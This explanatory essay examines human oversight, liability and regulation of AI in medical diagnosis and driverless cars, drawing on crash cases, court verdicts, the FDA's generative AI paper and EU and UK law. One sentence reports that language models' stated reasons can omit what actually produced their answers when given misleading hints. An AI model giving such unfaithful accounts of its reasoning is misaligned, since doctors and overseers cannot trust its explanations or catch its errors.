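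Practice and feedback keep a reviewer's judgement sharp. The Polish colonoscopy study is some evidence for the effect of practice. On feedback, Berger and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro's review and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the experiments with this feedback, though the evidence was weak. The difference was larger when participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice. In those experiments, the combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations with feedback and fell short by 0.31 without it. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could be responsible. But it is plausible that feedback helps, because people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out when the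 AI was wrong. In medicine, this would mean telling a radiologist about cancers that appeared in patients after she and the program had cleared them.

### Can required oversight do harm?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks governments put too much faith in human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms in public decisions. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the requirement also makes weak systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will have the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame that person.

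Green was writing about government decisions, but his argument fits the Tempe crash well. Uber's software could not reliably recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and it was on a public road at night only because someone sat behind the wheel. Her presence made the test seem safer than it was. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public could then review the case.

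Defenders of oversight can reply that average error rates understate its value. If a faulty update made a screening program clear every patient, even a nurse who had never caught a subtle mistake would probably notice that nobody had been referred all week. If she prevented 50 missed cases that week, the benefit might outweigh the harm from all the correct answers she overturned during the year. A human checker also gives patients someone who can answer for a decision, provided she had a real chance to change it.

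That reply justifies having people watch for obvious breakdowns, but not releasing a system with frequent subtle errors on the assumption that people will catch those too. A hospital or car company can measure how often they do. Airports already test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A hospital could similarly insert wrong results into its program's output, as long as it corrected them before they affected a patient. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share its doctors catch to within about ten percentage points. Tracking how often doctors overturn correct results would supply the other half of the formula.

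## Who answers when the decision is wrong?

When a doctor misses a disease or a driver hits a pedestrian, the victim or her family can usually ask the person who made the mistake for an explanation and compensation. IDx-DR and Waymo's cars mostly decide without a doctor or driver, so someone else has to answer for their errors, though it may not be fair to blame anyone.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

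Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. The core of his argument is:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore, nobody is to blame when such a machine does harm.

With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user could not expect a candle to explode. A learning machine has no complete description of how it will behave. Its programmers do not write the rules it follows and cannot read them in the finished network, and some machines keep changing while in use.

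One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If a healthy patient suffers because of a false alarm, he thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who made the right trade-off. An expert can't check every result either, because the program is meant for places without one.

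The second premise is weaker for the systems now in use than for the machines that most worried Matthias, which keep learning while in use. IDx-DR's software stayed the same throughout its trial, and Waymo updates its cars' software through releases that it evaluates first. Still, no engineer at either company could predict which patient or junction their system will get wrong next.

But a company can foresee roughly how many errors its system will make. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, can expect it to miss about 13 cases in 100. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible for one of them. That does not seem to follow. A man who drives with worn brakes does not know whom he will hit, but people rightly blame him for taking the risk. Similarly, the managers who release a program choose to expose patients to its error rate. Matthias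 accepts that a manufacturer could be to blame for selling a machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter.

Other philosophers deny that these machines act independently. A company sets its cars' goals, monitors them, and can update or stop them. The company is like an adult who directs a child in a robbery and is responsible even if the child does most of the work. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a related argument by Ezio Di Nucci that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the result.

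These replies identify someone who is responsible for the machine, but that person may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a maker tested its program carefully, published the error rate and sold it to clinics where patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. Releasing it was the right decision, and a patient whose disease it misses has nobody to blame. If the maker hid poor results, or a clinic used the program on patients it was not approved for, the patient can blame the maker or the clinic. The gap is therefore real but much narrower than Matthias suggests.

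Harm that is nobody's fault is not unique to AI. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. They would accept it for machines too, as long as the risk is as low as technically feasible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects that this lets engineers decide what is feasible, and therefore when they are blameless. Courts once relied on doctors in a similar way to say what counted as reasonable medical care, but have become less willing to do so.

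### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias's first premise is plausible for blame, but after an accident people also want an explanation and some assurance that it will not happen again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the problem into four gaps. The remedies in the table are examples of how their approach could apply to cars and medicine.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
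| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Clear duties for the managers who approve a release |
| Moral accountability | An explanation from the person using the system | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis | Training in what the program can and cannot do |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body | An agency that relies on a contractor's secret software | A duty to disclose how the software works |
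| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only a product's benefits | A named person with the knowledge and power to stop a release |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Insurance and taxes already spread the cost of many accidents that were nobody's fault, so victims can be compensated without anyone being blamed. But a compensated patient may still not know why the program missed her disease, and its maker may have done nothing about the error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that software whose decisions can be explained would be enough, because being able to explain a crash afterwards does not mean that anyone could have predicted it.

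Lang and colleagues consider a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant but defers to a program with a better record than his own. The program is wrong, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues propose that doctors, hospitals, programmers and companies should each voluntarily take on some responsibility for such harms, even when they are not strictly to blame. This could give the family an explanation and an apology, but a family that needs money should not have to depend on a company choosing to pay.

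### Blaming the nearest person

When several people contribute to an accident, the blame may fall on the wrong one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of a system she had little control over. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

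One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme and came back whenever a pilot began to correct it. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

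Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misjudged the flow of cooling water. Early reports blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of the water level.

She chose a few well-known accidents, so her work cannot show how often this happens. It also concerns public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than court judgments. She gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

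Several people involved with driverless cars could fill this role. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. Another candidate is the remote agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin, although Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a car past a loading bus.

### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would make it harder to blame the person in the driving seat. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a car authorised if it depends on a person to catch its mistakes. The government must also write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall.

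Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be its manufacturer. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. It can face regulatory sanctions if the car commits a traffic offence.

Some of these cars will have a person on board who can take over. While the car is driving itself, she is the "user-in-charge", and under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* she commits no offence through the way it drives. She must still be fit and qualified to drive, pay tolls and not leave the car parked illegally. If the car signals her to take control and she has not done so by the end of the warning period, she loses this protection. She keeps it, however, if the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, which the rules require it to do.

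The protection can continue after she takes over. Suppose the car enters a junction too fast and hands control back just before a collision. She commits no offence if the car's earlier actions caused the collision and she then drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver. Uber's operator in Tempe had no comparable protection. One weakness of the British rule is that she has to prove she was the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence will probably be the car's data, so she will need access to it.

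These rules deal with criminal offences. For compensation, the law firm Shoosmiths points to an earlier act, from 2018, which confirmed the role of insurers in paying victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Victims don't need to understand the software to get paid, because the insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

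No court has yet tested the new arrangement for self-driving cars. The government cannot authorise any car under the 2024 act until Parliament has approved the safety principles. In September 2026, Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare that the scheme still depended on secondary legislation and that the government aimed to implement it fully in 2027.

### Tesla and the distracted driver

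The United States has no equivalent national law, so juries often have to divide responsibility after a crash. The best-known case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

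Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million and made Tesla responsible for about $43 million of it. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of the total the company owed. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

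The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for encouraging misuse without excusing the driver. It does not bind other juries, and the case involved a level 2 system that the driver had to supervise. In a crash caused by a driverless taxi, there would be no driver to share the fault, as McGee did, and the company would be the obvious target of a lawsuit.

### Giving a ticket to a car without a driver

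Lawsuits usually follow an injury, but traffic police can deal with dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after seeing it make an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver.

California has since changed its law so that, from July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notice mainly gives the regulator information, whereas a ticket fines a human driver and may eventually lead to her losing her licence. That information may be more useful than a small fine, which would matter little to a company of Waymo's size, because a pattern of notices could reveal a fault in the whole fleet.

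### Doctors caught between two mistakes

An American patient who sues her doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused her injury. If she sues the maker of a program under product liability law, she generally has to show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings.

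A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis may be unable to show either that the doctor was negligent or that the product was defective. A doctor who used IDx-DR as directed on a suitable patient probably met the standard of care. The maker can argue that the program worked as described, because the maker had disclosed its error rate. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If the program only assists the doctor, the maker can also argue that the doctor made the decision.

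The doctor can risk liability whether or not she follows the program's advice. If she accepts wrong advice, a patient can argue that she should have used her own judgement. If she rejects correct advice, the program's output becomes evidence that the disease was detected and she ignored the finding.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the second danger is serious. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to consider the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI program had flagged the bleed, compared with a little over half if the radiologist had not used AI. Telling participants how often the program raised false alarms tended to weaken the effect.

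In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed an AI system's recommendation of the standard dose. They showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected its recommendation of an unusual dose.

These experiments are only a rough guide to verdicts, because the participants read a short description and do not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury does. But a doctor who knew of them could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the program is often her safest choice legally. Liability could then weaken the doctor's check on the program, because a doctor who follows every alert to avoid a lawsuit adds nothing to the program's judgement.

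One solution for autonomous programs is for the maker to accept liability. Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts liability for IDx-DR's diagnoses when clinics use the program as directed, and that it carries malpractice insurance. The AMA holds that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail. This makes sense for IDx-DR, because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has no way to check the result. But a promise that covers only correct use can still lead to disputes about whether the clinic followed the instructions.

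### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes some of the obstacles patients face in the United States. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless.

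A patient who has never seen the program's code or test results would normally find it very hard to prove that a defect harmed her. Under the directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

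The directive also covers products that change after they are sold. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from an update under its control, and courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing, as Matthias's manufacturer would, that the machine learned its dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory. But a form of the responsibility gap remains, because a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence.

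Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer is not always a defect. A court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect a screening test that never misses. A patient would have a much stronger case if the program missed the disease far more often in people of her age or ethnic group than the published average suggested.

Claims against a hospital that used a program carelessly depend on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims still depend mainly on each country's law.

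### One missed disease under three arrangements

Suppose a program tests 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 500 have retinopathy. At a sensitivity of 87%, it misses 65 of them. Most come to no lasting harm because a later test finds the disease in time, but five lose part of their sight. If each of the five is paid $400,000 in compensation, the total is $2 million, or $200 per test. All these figures except the sensitivity are invented.

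If the doctor alone is liable, a patient called Anna who has lost part of her sight must show that her doctor was careless, for example by ignoring her complaint of blurred vision. If the doctor followed the instructions, Anna probably gets nothing. If Anna wins, the doctor's insurer pays, but the doctor cannot repair the program and can only refer more patients to specialists or stop using it. The maker may never hear of the case.

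If the maker agrees to pay for every harmful miss, Anna needs to show only that the program cleared her when she had the disease and that she lost sight because of the delay. The maker pays her and receives the details of her case, including the photographs. Halving the misses would save the maker about $1 million per 10,000 tests, so it has a strong reason to improve the program, but the saving falls to $200,000 if only one injured patient in five makes a claim. The maker could also reduce misses by flagging many more healthy people, since it does not pay for their wasted appointments.

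A no-fault fund would pay Anna without requiring proof that anyone was careless or that the program was defective. New Zealand already has a public scheme of this kind for injuries caused by medical treatment. Suppose a levy of $200 on every test pays for the fund, and ten makers each sell 10,000 tests a year. If one maker halves its misses, it prevents $1 million of harm, but the levy falls to $190 for all ten, so that maker saves only $100,000. The fund could correct this by charging each maker according to its own record.

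| | Doctor liable | Maker liable for every harmful miss | No-fault fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Anna get paid? | Only if the doctor was careless | Yes, if the miss caused her loss | Yes, if the miss caused her loss |
| Who pays? | The doctor's insurer | The maker or its insurer | All makers, through the levy |
| Who learns about the error? | The doctor, and perhaps the maker | The maker | The fund, which can compare programs |
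| Who has reason to prevent the next one? | The doctor, who cannot change the program | The maker | Each maker, but only weakly under a flat levy |

For an autonomous test, holding the maker liable seems the best of the three options, because the maker can reduce the errors it pays for. The main weakness is that the maker may not share what it learns from those errors. Requiring makers to report every confirmed miss to the regulator would let other makers and clinics learn from the cases. For an assistive program, the doctor should remain liable for errors she had the time and information to catch.

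### Liability as a reason for trust

Liability gives people a reason to rely on a system only if the prospect of paying compensation leads the company to prevent errors, because compensation itself comes after the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that it always will, because some companies can easily afford to pay and risky behaviour that causes no provable harm usually goes unpunished. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting a child, so there was no injury to compensate, and the pressure on the company had to come from citations and regulators.

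A voluntary promise to pay can also be evidence of quality. In the example above, a maker whose program misses 13% of cases would expect to pay $200 per test. If the program missed 40%, the same promise would cost about $615 per test, so a maker that knew this would be reluctant to offer it. The promise is worth less if the company could go bankrupt before the claims arrive, since patients may discover the damage years later. Insurance helps with this, and an insurer that has to pay for the misses has its own reason to examine the program's error rate before setting a price.

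## How is permission given, watched over and withdrawn?

Few people can test a system before they rely on it. To measure IDx-DR's sensitivity to within five percentage points, a patient would need to try it on about 175 people already known to have retinopathy. A passenger could ride in driverless taxis all her life without learning how often they have fatal crashes. Both have to rely on an institution to judge the evidence.

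That makes sense only if the institution can see the evidence, including results that embarrass the company. It also needs enough independence to reach unwelcome conclusions and the power to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous. Independence is a matter of degree. Fees from device companies pay for part of the FDA's reviews, and governments may want quick approvals. When the FDA (2026) asked for views on regulating generative AI, it said the effort matched the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring new medical products to market faster. A regulator can also be too cautious, because people notice harm from a product it allowed more readily than harm from delaying one.

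### How a medical device reaches the American market

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States first states the software's intended use, meaning its purpose, the patients it suits and who will operate it. The FDA uses this statement to decide what evidence to require. A program that finds retinopathy in adults with diabetes needs a trial on those patients, and its maker cannot sell it as a test for glaucoma.

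The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The maker of a Class III device usually has to prove with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most Class II devices go through a shorter process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

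When a new type of device has no earlier one to be compared with, its maker can use the FDA's De Novo route if the risk is low or moderate, as IDx did in 2018. The FDA then creates a new category, with requirements that later devices in it must also meet. Other companies can apply for clearance by comparing their programs with the first one instead of arguing the whole case again, but a long chain of comparisons can gradually lower the standard.

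Software also changes after approval. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each test must reach. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program wants to support a second camera. It could promise to test the program on 500 new patients and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 85%. Once the FDA has agreed to the plan, the maker can release the update without a new application. Adding a test for glaucoma would fall outside the plan. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

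### Software that a doctor can check

Some medical software needs no FDA review. American law does not treat software as a device if it supports a health professional's decision and meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so IDx-DR would be a device even if a specialist checked every result.

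The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance also covers cases where the agency may choose not to enforce its rules, according to The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026).

The exemption is reasonable for a tool that calculates a published risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, because the doctor can check the calculation. It is harder to defend for a language model, because the model's stated reasons may leave out what actually produced the answer, as happened when researchers gave models misleading hints. A busy doctor may also rarely review the reasons, even when able to.

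### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the agency published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

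Generative AI fits poorly into the usual process because users can ask it anything, and it may answer the same question in different ways. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that many such devices run on another company's model, which that company can change at any time.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It lists four levels of independence. The examples in the table are illustrations.

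| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Non-directive | Gives a patient's risk of heart disease |
| Action-directing | Tells her to change the dose of a drug |
| Action-taking under a professional's supervision | Changes the dose while a nurse watches |
| Fully autonomous | Prescribes a drug without anyone's approval |

A function with little independence can still be risky if a mistake would cause severe harm. A chatbot that only advises a patient about chest pain could contribute to her death by telling her to wait until morning.

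One chatbot can also move between levels during a conversation. It may start by explaining blood pressure and end by telling the patient to stop taking her tablets. The FDA is therefore considering whole conversations when it assesses risk, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). An instruction would still be an instruction if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor". Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepts this point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

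A company cannot yet tell from these ideas what it must do. Covington points out that the paper does not match levels of risk to the three device classes or to particular amounts of evidence. It also does not settle which functions count as medical devices.

### Assessing software like a doctor

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot. Medical schools have the same problem with doctors, so they examine a sample of what students know and then supervise them in practice. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as saying it is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by this system.

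The assessment would have two stages. The first, benchmarking, would use standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, without involving patients. The second, clinical confirmation, would check whether the device works in realistic conditions. A company might run it on old patient records, have it talk to actors playing patients, or use "shadow deployment", in which it handles real cases but nobody acts on its answers. Riskier devices might need a randomised trial.

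The comparison with doctors has limits, because a student who passes her exams can usually also hold a useful conversation with a patient, and this is not true of language models. In the British experiment on judging symptoms, the models did well alone but did not help members of the public, a failure that benchmarking would have missed. Permission for any device that talks to patients should therefore depend mostly on the second stage, and the people in that test should be free to leave out important details, as real patients do.

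The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes certifying general competence and wants companies to test the specific tasks a device is meant for, such as taking a history or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This would make claims easier to check, but the AMIE trial showed that a list of tasks cannot cover everything patients bring up. A sensible assessment would thoroughly test the intended tasks and also how the device responds when a patient goes beyond them.

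### Monitoring in place of certainty

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, or have clinicians review a sample of conversations.

Such a review may take a long time to detect a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, and an update raises this to 2%. Reviewers would have to read about 800 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 conversations a week, this would take eight weeks. By then, a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day would have given dangerous advice about 5,600 more times than it would have without the update. Monitoring therefore works best when the number of users is small at first and grows only as evidence accumulates.

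The FDA has suggested a similar trade before. Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm that advises device makers, says earlier guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The FDA is already trying something like it in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

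How well AI products are monitored also depends on who monitors them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the emphasis on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening".

A device maker may not know that the model in its product has changed. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. Because this would be voluntary, it would help least with developers who have something to hide. A contract requiring the developer to announce every change would protect patients better, and so would keeping the old version running until the device maker has tested the new one.

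### Responses and next steps

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and harm but wants objective criteria, so that companies classify similar products the same way. It also worries that if a small difference in wording meant a much longer review, companies would design their products around the sharp boundaries between categories instead of the risk.

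The Chamber also argues that a product should not count as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares a patient for her next appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that tells her to change her medication today. But a patient is less able than a doctor to spot a wrong answer, so the FDA has good reason to ask who will check the output before anyone acts on it.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers and healthcare providers both have a financial interest in this decision, since whoever is responsible will probably bear the cost. MedTech Dive reported a similar split in responses to an earlier FDA request about monitoring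 AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups thought monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and device companies preferred to keep the existing rules.

Some critics think the proposals leave out the most dangerous products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. General chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, although many people ask them about symptoms. A company can therefore face a long review for selling a carefully limited medical chatbot, but none for selling a general one that answers the same questions.

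Rick Abramson, head of the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This could take years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed long after. New laws may also be necessary. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says they almost certainly will be, while Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers.

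On 29 October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the draft would let outside organisations review low- or moderate-risk software and provide for a public meeting on how to divide liability. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so someone else will have to take up the bill.

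### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let software make one kind of medical decision by itself. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which a program from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the program can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's approval.

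Renewing a prescription is easier than making a diagnosis, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But a patient's kidneys may have got worse since then, or she may have started another drug that interacts with the first. The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out of such decisions puts patients at risk. The 250 reviews are likely to catch common errors but could miss rare ones. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

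### Cars that their makers certify

No American agency has to approve the safety of a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can buy cars and test them later, and it can investigate if something seems wrong. But no federal standard tests whether software can drive, so a manufacturer could truthfully certify a car that fails to stop for stopped school buses if the car meets the existing standards.

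Tesla designed the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, without a steering wheel or pedals. Regulators wrote many of the standards for cars with a human driver, so someone has to decide how they apply to a car with no controls. Under self-certification, the manufacturer decides first. Tesla's certification of the Cybercab came under inquiry in 2026. Even if Tesla proves that the car meets every standard, this will show very little about how safely it drives.

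Federal oversight of driverless cars happens mostly after they reach the road. Companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA within days, and the agency can look for patterns and demand more information. If a company finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. The repair is usually a software update, so a recall may not take any cars off the road.

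States decide who may operate self-driving cars on their roads, and California requires more than most. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. At each stage, officials can review the company's record before more people are exposed to its cars. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

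### How Cruise lost its permit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, which is often the right thing to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

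Cruise staff met officials from the DMV the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop and had not mentioned that the car moved again. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video in some meetings with regulators. Staff knew the car had dragged the woman and did not point it out. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

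On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. That December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, which had never resumed driverless service.

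A human driver started the crash, and Cruise could repair the software fault that made it worse. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, its suspension might have been shorter. A regulator can forgive a fault more easily than concealment, because it relies on the company for evidence about every later fault.

The DMV's power to stop the cars worked well, but the agency had poor access to evidence. If the other agency had not mentioned the dragging, Cruise's cars might have stayed on the road with the same fault for weeks longer. Requiring companies to hand over the complete recording of every serious crash within a day or two would make officials less dependent on what a company chooses to show them.

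### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. The act does not set a minimum, such as 85% sensitivity, because the right figure depends on the system's purpose.

Makers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. The act specifically requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is better than only requiring a person to be present, but a radiologist who knows about the bias may still accept a wrong suggestion. The rule would protect patients better if makers had to measure how many of the system's errors overseers catch.

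Most diagnostic software in Europe already needs approval under medical device law from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this check as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it lets the notified body check a device against both laws in a single assessment. For cars, European authorities must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the AI Act's requirements apply only through later changes to the vehicle rules.

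The high-risk requirements are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, patients depend on medical device law. That law already allows some uses of language models in Europe, where Prof. Valmed is on sale. In the United States, the FDA has authorised no generative device.

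### What medicine and driving could borrow

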